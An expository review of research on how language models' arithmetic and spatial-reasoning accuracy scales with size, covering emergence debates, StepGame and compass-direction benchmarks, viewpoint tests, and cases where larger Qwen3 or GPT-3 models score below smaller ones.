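Henighan and colleagues used a single multiplication question, whose answer many children know by heart. To study mathematics more generally, they trained separate models on computer-generated problems. On problems harder than those in training, the part of the loss above its floor fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.16, compared with 0.07 for ordinary language. Those models were trained only on mathematics, so the 0.16 exponent doesn't carry over directly to GPT-3, but it shows that loss on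 a particular kind of problem can fall much faster than loss on text as a whole.

### Replies to the objection

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the re-scoring did not fully rule out emergence. One practical objection is that the re-scoring gives partial credit for wrong answers. If the right total is 1,243 and a model writes 1,143, three of the four digits are right, but the total can't be used on an invoice. Exact match measures what the user needs, and by that measure GPT-3's three-digit subtraction went from almost useless to fairly reliable between one model size and the next.

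This does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who asked whether the change in the model was sudden and unpredictable. A skill can improve gradually and still become useful quite abruptly. The distinction matters to forecasters because gradual improvement might give some warning.

A more serious challenge is that some abilities seem to appear only past a certain point, even under smooth scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. The models shared the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text, but the amount of training varied. They then plotted accuracy on 12 tests against loss instead of size.

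Models with the same loss got about the same accuracy whatever their size, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less. Accuracy improved steadily from the start on eight of the twelve tests, but on the other four it didn't rise above the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

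Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold on the two multiple-choice exams came from the scoring. They replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which varies continuously, and found the threshold in the same place.

They also used the Brier score, with which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear in several BIG-bench tasks. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. Du and colleagues pointed out that this score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question gets 1.5 on average if it always chooses A with certainty, and 0.75 if it gives every option 25%. The drop from 1.5 to 0.75 looks like substantial progress, but neither model knows anything about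 the subject, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge.

Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the BIG-bench tasks and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model had done better than guessing. This conclusion is less certain than Du and colleagues' own results, because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled their scores.

A related problem is that the loss on the right answer can fall even when a model is no better at telling that answer from wrong ones. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which this loss fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks, but the loss on the wrong options fell as well, and the two separated only late in training. The same could happen with 6 times 4. A model that has only learned to answer such questions with a number will give both 24 and 23 a higher probability than before.

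If loss is what matters, the size at which an ability appears will depend on how the developers trained the model. With a fixed amount of training data, Du and colleagues write the loss as a floor plus a power law:

L(N) = L_∞ + (N_0 / N)^α

Here L_∞ is the floor, while N_0 and α are constants. If an ability starts at a loss of η, it will appear once the number of parameters exceeds

N = N_0 × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

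Better training lowers the loss at a given size, so a model reaches η with fewer parameters. This could explain why arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA. However, the figure of 2.2 cannot be applied to either family, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

This evidence is indirect for simple arithmetic. Du and colleagues used smooth scoring only on the multiple-choice exams and marked the word problems by exact match. They also suggested that a model might learn a pattern such as addition while still poor at predicting text in general. Their results make a true threshold for sums more plausible, but Du and colleagues did not measure one.

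### Repeated training runs

Each of these curves is based on one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answers written backwards and hints marking the position of each digit. The models were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

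At many sizes, some models handled the longer sums well, others failed, and few came in between. As size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size might therefore see either a jump or a smooth rise by chance.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the scoring objection can't explain the split. Models with a single layer were perfect on sums of the lengths they were trained on, but they never succeeded on the longer sums, however wide the layer. When the researchers kept the width fixed and added layers, the first successful runs had three layers, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were much deeper.

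GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model may therefore have scored higher or lower than is typical for its size. The comparison is limited because Zhao and colleagues tested sums longer than any in training, and results on unfamiliar problems tend to vary more between runs. But nobody trained GPT-3 several times at each size, so its curve doesn't show how much a second 13-billion-parameter model would have differed from the first.

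Work on other tests gives more support to smooth measures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a project that compared models trained on 25 collections of text. Measures based on the probability of the right answer made results on five tests more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the final compute. The five included MMLU and two programming tests, but no test of plain arithmetic.

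### The OPT and Pythia models

A later study, Marín's *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), tested models from two other families. It used seven OPT models from Meta, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and five Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. The models answered 250 arithmetic problems of varying difficulty and 250 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on school and university mathematics, including abstract algebra.

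As model size increased, arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%, or from 6 right answers to about 78, far more than chance would produce. The loss on these problems fell by 27%. The same increase in size reduced the loss on the right answers to the MMLU mathematics questions by a similar amount, 31%, but accuracy on those questions stayed between 19% and 20%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

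Marín concluded that the models had become more confident in wrong answers and had reached a ceiling. A simpler explanation for the scores below chance is that the models may have given nearly the same answers, for instance by choosing the same letter almost every time. If that letter was right for about a fifth of these questions, every model would have scored about 20% without any knowledge of mathematics or any systematic preference for wrong answers. Scores across all sizes varied only between 19.2% and 20.4% (48 to 51 right answers out of 250), which is less than they typically would have if each model had been guessing independently.

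The flat line in OPT and Pythia could be the stretch before a rise rather than a ceiling, and better training might bring about that rise without more parameters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU as a whole, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Du and colleagues saw accuracy rise above guessing once the loss was low enough, and they noted that even the largest Pythia model had not reached that point. They also pointed out that LLaMA-13B, a later model that Meta trained on more text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

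The arithmetic result has the same direction as the GPT-3 curve, but the scores aren't comparable because Marín did not report how many digits his problems had. His figures also vary between experiments. In a second test, which swapped parts of two OPT models, the unaltered 6.7-billion-parameter model got 70% on arithmetic and 44% on MMLU. Both are more than twice the best scores in the main experiment. The scores in the second test are all multiples of a tenth or a sixteenth, which suggests it used only 10 to 16 questions per task. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and left open whether the flat scores came from the models' design or their training.

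## Prepositions, positions and directions across model sizes

When a spatial question takes several steps, a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong, as in a long sum. Unlike digits, the words in spatial questions can change meaning with the situation. The tests below use only text, so errors in reading pictures do not affect the results.

### What a spatial question requires

The preposition in a description affects what can be inferred from it. A coin in a cup is wherever the cup is, but if the cup is against a lamp and the lamp is against a wall, the cup may not be against the wall.

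The meaning of "left" also depends on the viewpoint. Two people facing each other across a table disagree about which cup is on the left, and "left of the bed" can mean the left as seen from the door or the left of someone lying in it. Many text-only tests avoid this ambiguity by fixing one viewpoint, as on a map.

Questions often ask for the inverse of a stated relation. If the lamp is left of the clock, the clock is right of the lamp. Both parts of a diagonal direction flip, so upper left becomes lower right.

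To chain several relations, a model can place the objects on a grid. Take these three facts:

- The vase is right of the bowl.
- The vase is below the clock.
- The lamp is left of the clock.

We can answer "Where is the lamp in relation to the bowl?" by placing the bowl at (0, 0). Each step right adds 1 to the first coordinate, and each step up adds 1 to the second.

1. The vase is right of the bowl: (0, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 0).
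2. The clock is above the vase, which is the inverse of the second fact: (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).
3. The lamp is left of the clock: (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 1).

The lamp is directly above the bowl. This assumes that every step is the same length and that "right of" means directly to the right, neither higher nor lower. In a real room, the lamp could be well to the left of the bowl.

*SpaRC and SpaRP* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) shows that such conventions can change the right answer. Suppose A is left of B and B is above C. Under the grid convention, A is to the upper left of C. Under the looser rules of another test, SPARTUN, the direction between A and C can't be determined. Each answer is valid under its own convention, so a model that reads the words in their everyday sense may be marked wrong unless the prompt explains which convention applies.

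Small error rates compound over a chain of steps, as they do over the digits of a sum. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all the steps right 73% of the time for three steps, 59% for five and 35% for ten. To reach 90% on ten steps, it needs about 99% on each. Real scores can be a little higher because two mistakes may cancel out, and a model can still guess the right answer after a mistake.

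### The main tests

| Test | What the model has to find | Steps | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, positional task | whether one shape is left of, right of, above or below another | 1–2 | yes or no |
| StepGame | the direction from one object to another | 1–10 | eight directions or "overlap" |
| Cardinal directions | where a lake, park, sea or road lies from a traveller | 1 | eight compass directions |
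| SpaRP | every relation that holds between two objects | varies | one or more labels |

The positional task in bAbI, a collection of toy reading tasks from 2015, is the simplest of these. Shi, Zhang and Lipani designed *StepGame* (2022) to test longer chains. They trained small neural networks on it, and all five existing designs they compared became less accurate as the number of steps grew. The test has a clean version, which states only the facts needed, and a noisy version, which adds irrelevant facts.

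The chance level in StepGame depends on the number of steps. If each step is equally likely to go in any of the eight directions, always answering with the same diagonal scores 12.5% on one-step questions. It scores about 18% on ten-step questions, because most objects end up diagonal to each other after ten steps.

StepGame also had a fault that made long chains look harder than they were. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked the 214 sentence templates and found 14 that did not match their intended relation, some because the two objects were reversed. The faulty templates affected 8% of one-step questions in the clean version and 54% of ten-step questions, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored lower on longer chains.

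Rizvi and colleagues built SpaRP from SPARTUN, StepGame and two new variants of StepGame with different conventions about distance and the size of objects. They treat "upper left" as two labels, "above" and "left". The exact match score requires the complete set of labels, while the F1 score gives credit for each correct label and penalises extra ones.

### Accuracy by number of steps

Li and colleagues corrected the clean questions and then tested three OpenAI models on them. Each prompt contained five solved examples. For the last two columns of the table, the examples also showed how to find the next linked object, restate the relation and add the coordinates. GPT-4 answered only 20 questions for each number of steps, while the other two models each answered 100.

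| Steps | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3 Davinci | GPT-4 | Davinci with working | GPT-4 with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 77% | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 43% | 42% | 70% | 48% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 21% | 55% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 29% | 25% | 40% | 46% | 85% |
| 7 | 29% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 20% | 22% | 25% | 32% | 65% |

From two to five steps, GPT-4's scores without showing its working were close to 69%, 57%, 47% and 39%, the scores expected if it had an 83% chance of getting each step right. At ten steps, the three models scored between 20% and 25% without showing their working, which is hard to distinguish from the 18% scored by always choosing the same diagonal.

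The better models had little trouble reading single sentences. Li and colleagues asked models to extract the relation from each of 200 sentences. Davinci made 2 mistakes and GPT-3.5 Turbo made 8, but Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, made 119. Curie misread 11 of the 44 sentences about left and right and 41 of the 53 about above and below. When a separate logic program combined the relations Davinci extracted, it answered 998 of 1,000 questions correctly.

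Davinci could therefore interpret the sentences but not combine them reliably. It got only 77% of the one-step questions right, perhaps because some of them require reversing the stated relation.

Writing out the working helped GPT-4 far more than it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy at ten steps rose only from 20% to 24%. In another experiment, GPT-4 found the chain of linked objects by exploring several possible paths, and each model then used it to do the calculation. At ten steps, GPT-4 got 95% right, Davinci 50% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35%. The two weaker models often failed even when given the chain, so finding it was only part of their difficulty.

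These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Li and colleagues used Curie 001 and Davinci 003, which come from different releases.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. Rizvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 their own version of StepGame, with solved examples that showed the working, and it got 24% right over all chain lengths. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 averaged 47% over ten scores, even with no working shown. The two studies used different prompts, scoring and versions of the test.

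Newer models still lose accuracy sharply on longer chains of steps when they work from text alone. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) reports this result from a StepGame test with 500 questions for each number of steps. Turning the description into a grid helped, especially for Llama 3.1 70B, and raised the overall accuracy of small models by up to 25%. On SPARTUN, GPT-5.1 already did well from the text alone.

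### Compass directions

When someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, the lake is to their west. The direction they walk doesn't change this. But on the east shore of an island, the sea is to the east.

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, generated questions like these from six templates and found no model that answered them reliably. They varied the directions, the grammatical person ("I am", "she is" and so on) and the means of travel. That gave 5,760 questions, each with eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%.

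Cohn and Blackwell repeated their study in 2025 with 28 models (*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*). The lowest score was 16%, from OLMo 2, one of four smaller models that ran on a laptop. The best of those four, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, scored 41%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model in the original study, had scored 60%. In the repeat, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 92%.

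Most of o1's errors came from one template, about a road, on which it scored 55%. The six templates have equal numbers of questions, so o1 must have scored about 99% on the other five. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, got every road question wrong and every other question right. Cohn and Blackwell suspected that GPT-4.5 had trained on their questions, but they acknowledged that the road template was ambiguous. GPT-4.5 gave the direction of the road itself in 91% of its answers to that template, which suggests that it misread the question.

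Size does not obviously explain these differences. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did about as well as Mistral Small with 24 billion. DeepSeek's reasoning model did much better than the ordinary chat model DeepSeek trained it from. The prompt called for only the answer, but the reasoning models could still work through the problem first.

Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the traveller was walking or hiking, and worst when the traveller was unicycling, racing or driving. The mode of travel would not affect a model that had fully worked out the geometry.

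### Two sizes of Llama 2

Rizvi and colleagues compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Exact-match accuracy on StepGame was 0.1% for the smaller model and 10.6% for the larger. On the other three sets, the smaller model scored below 1% and the larger scored 9% to 10%. They concluded that spatial reasoning improves substantially with size.

The StepGame scores are weaker evidence of spatial reasoning than they appear. Always answering with the same diagonal would score about 15% over chains of one to ten steps, and both models scored lower. Scores so far below guessing suggest that the models often failed to answer in the required form. The larger model may have been better at following the format, and not necessarily better at reasoning about space.

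Further training largely closed the gap. After Rizvi and colleagues trained both models on worked solutions, the smaller one scored 13.7% on StepGame and the larger 16.6%. The smaller model did better on the two new variants, scoring 27% to the larger model's 19.5% on one and 31% to 20% on the other, although their F1 scores were nearly equal. The near-zero scores before this training therefore did not reflect a fixed limit for a model with 13 billion parameters.

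### A ladder of six sizes

In a later and much more controlled experiment, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes from scratch with the same data and nearly the same settings. Within each layer, the models send a token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the researchers counted the parameters each token uses, which range from 71 million to 3 billion. The largest model has roughly 30 billion parameters in total, judging by its published dimensions.

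Each model size had two versions, each trained on 325 billion tokens. Of these, 250 billion came from ordinary text and 75 billion from web pages and captions that combined text with pictures. One version received the image content. For the other, a fixed blank token replaced every piece of every image, while the text, its order and the number of tokens stayed the same. Any difference between the two versions should therefore come from the images, apart from random variation between runs.

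After training, all the models answered text-only questions from 15 spatial tests, sorted into six groups. Each prompt included five examples with worked solutions. The overall score is the average of the six group scores.

| Parameters used per token | Overall, images | Overall, blanks | StepGame, images | StepGame, blanks | bAbI positional, images | bAbI positional, blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
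| 71 million | 15.4% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 13.5% | 28.5% | 47.3% |
| 128 million | 24.3% | 20.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 47.1% |
| 340 million | 25.0% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 17.1% | 47.7% | 48.4% |
| 590 million | 28.1% | 27.0% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| 874 million | 30.3% | 29.1% | 21.7% | 22.3% | 47.7% | 48.9% |
| 3 billion | 44.3% | 39.9% | 33.1% | 30.0% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

The overall score rose with each increase in model size in both conditions, but the score on the simplest task, bAbI's yes-or-no questions about position, did not. Every model up to 874 million parameters did no better than guessing on these questions, and with blanks even the largest model scored barely above 50%.

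With images, the largest model scored 58%, about four standard errors above guessing, but this score was not stable, since the same model had scored 51% slightly earlier in training, after 300 billion tokens. By the end of training, it also solved 52% of the school word problems in GSM8K, so skill at those problems did not make it reliable on questions about left and right.

Averaging the tests within each group shows where accuracy rose most from the smallest model to the largest.

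| Task group | With images | Gain | With blanks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 12% to 61% | 49 points | 24% to 58% | 34 points |
| Geometry | 20% to 48% | 28 points | 12% to 44% | 32 points |
| Planning | 0% to 28% | 27 points | 0% to 21% | 21 points |
| Navigation | 20% to 45% | 25 points | 16% to 42% | 26 points |
| Finding objects | 16% to 40% | 24 points | 13% to 33% | 21 points |
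| Spatial relations | 24% to 44% | 20 points | 26% to 41% | 15 points |

Accuracy rose least on spatial relations, the group that includes StepGame and bAbI's positional task. The large gain in physical common sense is partly misleading, because much of it probably came from learning to give a usable answer. The only test in that group offers two solutions to an everyday problem, so guessing gives 50%. The smallest models scored far below that, and only the largest scored clearly above it.

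The planning test requires a full list of moves for building a tower of blocks, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. With images, models of up to 590 million parameters never built a tower of five or more blocks. The success rate was 0.8% at 874 million and 17% at 3 billion. Wu and colleagues call this emergence, but add that the results do not establish a sharp transition.

Image content gave the largest model an advantage of 4.4 points but gave the 340-million-parameter model none. During the largest model's training, the benefit was most consistent in finding objects, navigation and planning, which all involve keeping track of how things are arranged. Images made almost no difference to the loss on ordinary text. Most of the improvement with size therefore came without any image content.

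Scores on some individual tests dipped as model size increased. On a test of identifying a shape from its drawing coordinates, the models trained with images scored 29% at 128 million parameters, 13% at 590 million and 71% at 3 billion. The test has 244 questions, so the drop from 29% to 13% is more than four standard errors. But the largest model's score swung between 31% and 71% over the last 100 billion tokens of training, so the dip may reflect when training stopped rather than model size.

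The overall scores also changed late in training. Between 300 and 325 billion tokens, the largest model's score rose from 38.6% to 44.3% with images and from 36.2% to 39.9% with blanks. If training had stopped at 300 billion tokens, the gain from the second-largest model to the largest would have looked much smaller. Wu and colleagues also trained only one model per size and condition.

As in the GPT-3 family, the larger models used more training compute, and that difference explains the results about as well as size does. After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model had used about as much compute as the 874-million-parameter model used in its full training. With images, the larger model scored 32.9% and the smaller one 30.3%.

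Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning in 96 responses and found serious errors in nine of the 27 that had the right final answer. In one wrong response, the largest model had the information that the bathroom was north of the bedroom and the bedroom north of the hallway, but it gave the route from the bathroom to the hallway as south and then north. It had reversed the first relation but not the second.

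This evidence is more limited than the arithmetic results, which include eight sizes of GPT-3, scores for different numbers of digits and hundreds of repeated training runs. Wu and colleagues do not report StepGame accuracy by number of steps, so their results do not show how many steps models of each size can handle before they start to fail. The range of model sizes may also stop too early. The largest model used about 6 × 10^21 operations in training, close to the figure for the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-3's addition scores rose steeply only at larger sizes.

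### Changes of viewpoint

Capable models now rarely misread a simple preposition when a single relation is stated plainly. Finer distinctions can still cause errors. Rizvi and colleagues found that models often confused "inside" with "inside and touching". Models that answer without working through the steps remain unreliable on long chains of relations. Changes of viewpoint cause larger drops in accuracy, even in short descriptions.

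*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in eight languages on descriptions of 100 simulated houses. The easiest questions ask for stated facts about objects. Harder ones ask how directions change when the viewpoint moves or rotates. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the factual questions right but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions.

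Two of the models, from the Qwen2.5 family, differ mainly in size. Their average scores over the eight languages were:

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of viewpoint | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| Tracking events that move objects | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| Writing out the scene as a graph | 62.3% | 71.6% |

A model more than four times as large did better on the other two tasks, but almost no better on changes of viewpoint. Two sizes are too few to show whether an even larger model would improve on viewpoint changes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 points but lowered the smaller Qwen model's by 16.

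A low score on these viewpoint questions doesn't mean that a model is failing at something easy, because people find them hard too. Pan and colleagues gave a sample to at least three native speakers of each language, who were not allowed to take notes and got none right. The same people got about 41% of the event-tracking questions right. Pan and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is holding the whole scene in working memory.

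*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) includes some questions that are closer to everyday life, such as one about a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The person's left hand points east, but models tend to answer west, perhaps because "left" and "west" often go together on maps.

Jiang and colleagues compared models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion. On questions about stated facts, DeepSeek got 91% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B got 90%. On questions that required a change of perspective, DeepSeek got 86% and Qwen3-8B got 62%.

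Accuracy on relative position depended on how the description gave directions. When it used compass points or other fixed references, each model answered 50 of 56 questions correctly. When it used directions relative to an observer or an object, such as "left of the bed", each answered 12 of 28 correctly. The second sample is small, with a 95% interval for accuracy of about 27% to 61%, but the larger model did no better on it.

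Spatial tests also measure how well a model handles the language of the question. In Pan and colleagues' test, average scores were about 25 points lower in Arabic than in English and 20 points lower in Thai.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, examined the internal workings of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The models had to choose answers without first writing out any reasoning. In English, the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions correctly answered 49% of questions about chained relations and 62% of questions about a final position after a series of moves. It scored 28% on questions that required tracking which way someone was facing through a series of turns, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

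An and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. An R² of 1 means the probe's estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. For the relative positions of objects, the best R² in Qwen was 0.37, in a middle layer, and it fell sharply towards the layers that produce the answer. For the direction someone was facing, R² was about zero in every layer. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also altered the middle layers directly. This shifted Qwen's answers about final positions, while altering the last layers had little effect.

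Llama got only 4% of the chained-relation questions right in English, far below chance. Yet the probe recovered relative positions from Llama about as well as from Qwen, with an R² of 0.38.

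## Released models that score below smaller ones

Developers sometimes release a larger model that scores below a smaller one from the same family. Three cases involve arithmetic or spatial questions: GPT-3 on sums with three numbers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on basic mathematics and on path-drawing puzzles. Before concluding that the larger model is worse at the task, we need to rule out chance and check whether it wrote its answers in a form that the scoring did not accept.

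### GPT-3 on three one-digit numbers

The table gives the accuracy of all eight GPT-3 models on 2,000 problems such as "(2 * 4) * 6".

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.25% | 1.90% | 1.70% |
| 350 million | 2.95% | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| 760 million | 2.75% | 2.85% | 3.90% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.05% | 3.65% | 5.75% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.30% | 6.45% | 6.20% |
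| 6.7 billion | 2.35% | 9.15% | 7.60% |
| 13 billion | 0.75% | 8.20% | 9.95% |
| 175 billion | 9.75% | 14.3% | 21.3% |

With no examples, accuracy drops sharply twice as model size increases. The 760-million-parameter model got 55 problems right and the 1.3-billion model got one, a drop of about seven standard errors. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, correct answers fell from 47 to 15, a drop of about four standard errors. The standard error formula is unreliable for a score as low as one in 2,000, but the first drop is still very unlikely to be chance. If the two models were equally good, a 55-to-1 split would be as unlikely as getting heads only once in 56 coin tosses.

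Solved examples remove both dips. With 50 examples, accuracy rises with each increase in model size. With one example, accuracy falls only once, from 9.15% to 8.20%, a drop of about one standard error. A single solved problem is unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, so it probably showed the 1.3-billion-parameter model what kind of answer to write.

The same model also scored below a smaller one on two word puzzles when the prompt contained no examples. On one type of anagram, accuracy fell from 2.69% at 760 million parameters to 0.01% at 1.3 billion. On a puzzle that rotates the letters of a word, it fell from 2.85% to zero. Neither puzzle involves arithmetic, and both drops disappear when the prompt includes examples. On Word in Context, all eight models scored exactly 0% without examples, although guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the models' answers were not in an accepted form.

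The dips on the three-number problems are real, but the scores are also too low to show much about arithmetic, because the models had little measurable skill at this task. If the digits 0 to 9 and the operations +, − and × all come up equally often, the answer is 0 in about 9% of problems, largely because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. A model that always wrote "0" would beat seven of the eight zero-shot scores. Even with 50 examples, only the largest model did clearly better than always answering 0.

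### Qwen3 on basic mathematics

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues tested 53 models on 14 tasks in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025). In ten of the tasks, the model gets a list of numbers and has to add, multiply or sort them, find the largest, smallest, mean, median or mode, or count the odd or even ones. In the other four, it gets two numbers and has to compare, subtract or divide them, or find their absolute difference.

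The numbers range from −1,000 to 1,000. Most lists contain 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers, which makes many of the problems much longer than a two-digit sum. A program generated new problems for the test, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Each open-weight model answered three sets of 1,000 problems per task, or 42,000 problems in all.

| Qwen3 parameters | Accuracy | Reported spread | Answers in required format | Average tokens written |
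|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | ±3.5 | 83.9% | 3,163 |
| 1.7 billion | 70.2% | ±3.6 | 86.5% | 3,157 |
| 4 billion | 81.9% | ±3.0 | 91.6% | 3,091 |
| 8 billion | 82.1% | ±3.2 | 91.6% | 3,028 |
| 14 billion | 86.5% | ±2.9 | 99.3% | 3,608 |
| 32 billion | 84.1% | ±2.8 | 93.1% | 2,846 |

It is unclear whether the 2.4-point drop at the end is more than chance. Srivastava and colleagues describe the spread as the standard deviation across the three sets of problems. If so, the drop is about one standard error. But with 14,000 problems in each set, the random choice of problems should produce a spread of about 0.3 points, a tenth of the reported figure, so the reported spread must include some other variation or measure something else. If we ignore it and treat all 42,000 problems as independent, the drop is almost ten standard errors.

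The prompt required models to put the final answer inside a "boxed" marker. The share of answers in that format fell from 99% for the 14-billion model to 93% for the 32-billion one, a larger drop than in accuracy. If every answer outside the box had counted as wrong, accuracy on the boxed answers would have been 87% for the 14-billion model and 90% for the 32-billion one, putting the larger model ahead. Format probably explains less of the accuracy drop than this calculation suggests, because the scoring program also searched the rest of the reply for an answer, and the researchers say they excluded replies that it could not read.

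Results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest how much answer format can affect measured accuracy. In the main comparison, the model put 63% of its answers in the required format and its accuracy was 55%. In a separate experiment, with extra reasoning switched off, it put 95% in that format and its accuracy was 92%.

The 14-billion model may also be the outlier. It followed the format better than any other Qwen3 model, and if it were left out, accuracy would rise with each increase in size. In the older Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose steadily from 21% at 0.5 billion parameters to 75% at 72 billion, with no dip across the seven sizes.

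Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up competing rules of thumb, some of which interfere with basic operations. The Qwen3 drop is too small and uncertain to support that explanation, and so is the drop in their other example, where GPT-4.1 scored 89.9% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.2%. OpenAI's models answered only 100 problems per task, so chance could easily explain a 0.3-point difference.

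### Longer reasoning

Training can change accuracy on these tasks even when model size stays the same. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning both have 14 billion parameters, but Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning to write out long chains of reasoning. Phi-4 got 79% right with an average of 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning got 72% right with an average of 6,066.

In one example, Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning both correctly divided 846 by 18, but Phi-4 used 47 tokens while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456, because it went on to check its answer by multiplying, factorising both numbers and estimating. Srivastava and colleagues sorted about 5,000 responses by hand and found that much of the extra length came from repeated checks, irrelevant detours and models contradicting their own correct work. The extra steps were useful in about 11% of the long answers.

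Reasoning training did, however, raise accuracy in the 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4, from 55% to 70%. The larger version leads this one by 24 points when neither has reasoning training, but by only 2 points when both do.

A limit on answer length can also lower the score of a model that writes long answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's score fell from 72% to 53%. If a larger model tends to write more than a smaller one, the same limit will cut off more of its answers and may push its score below the smaller model's.

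The researchers could set how much some models reasoned before answering. The table shows results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but their names suggest that mini and nano are smaller.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52% | 90% | 84% |
| Low | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Medium | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| High | 96% | 97% | 97% |

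At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 6 points below GPT-5-mini. At low effort it scored 2 points above, so a test run only at minimal effort would have shown the larger model doing worse. GPT-5 gained only one more point beyond low effort, but it was already getting 96% right and had little room to improve. The small gain is therefore weak evidence for Srivastava and colleagues' view that extra reasoning is mostly wasted.

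As Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning budget increased, its accuracy fell from 90% to 71% and then recovered to 89%. The share of its answers in the required format followed the same pattern, falling from 87% to 74% and then returning to 87%.

### Qwen3 on path-drawing puzzles

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also scores below the 14-billion-parameter one on a spatial test, and the drop is much larger. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 puzzles that involve drawing a line through a small grid from a start point to an end point. The line must not cross itself and must follow rules such as passing through every dot or separating squares of different colours. People solve 98% of the puzzles. The best of the eight models in the main comparison, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 22% when it had to give the whole path in one answer.

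In that one-answer setting, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 12.6% of the puzzles (63). The 32-billion-parameter model solved 5.2% (26), fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model. The drop between the two larger models is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kaesberg and colleagues then tested the models in Spatial-Gym, where a model chooses one move at a time from a list of legal moves. Accuracy now rose with every increase in size, from 2.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.6% at 32 billion. They concluded that the 32-billion-parameter model had probably made more formatting errors in the one-answer setting. That would fit its weaker formatting in the basic mathematics test.

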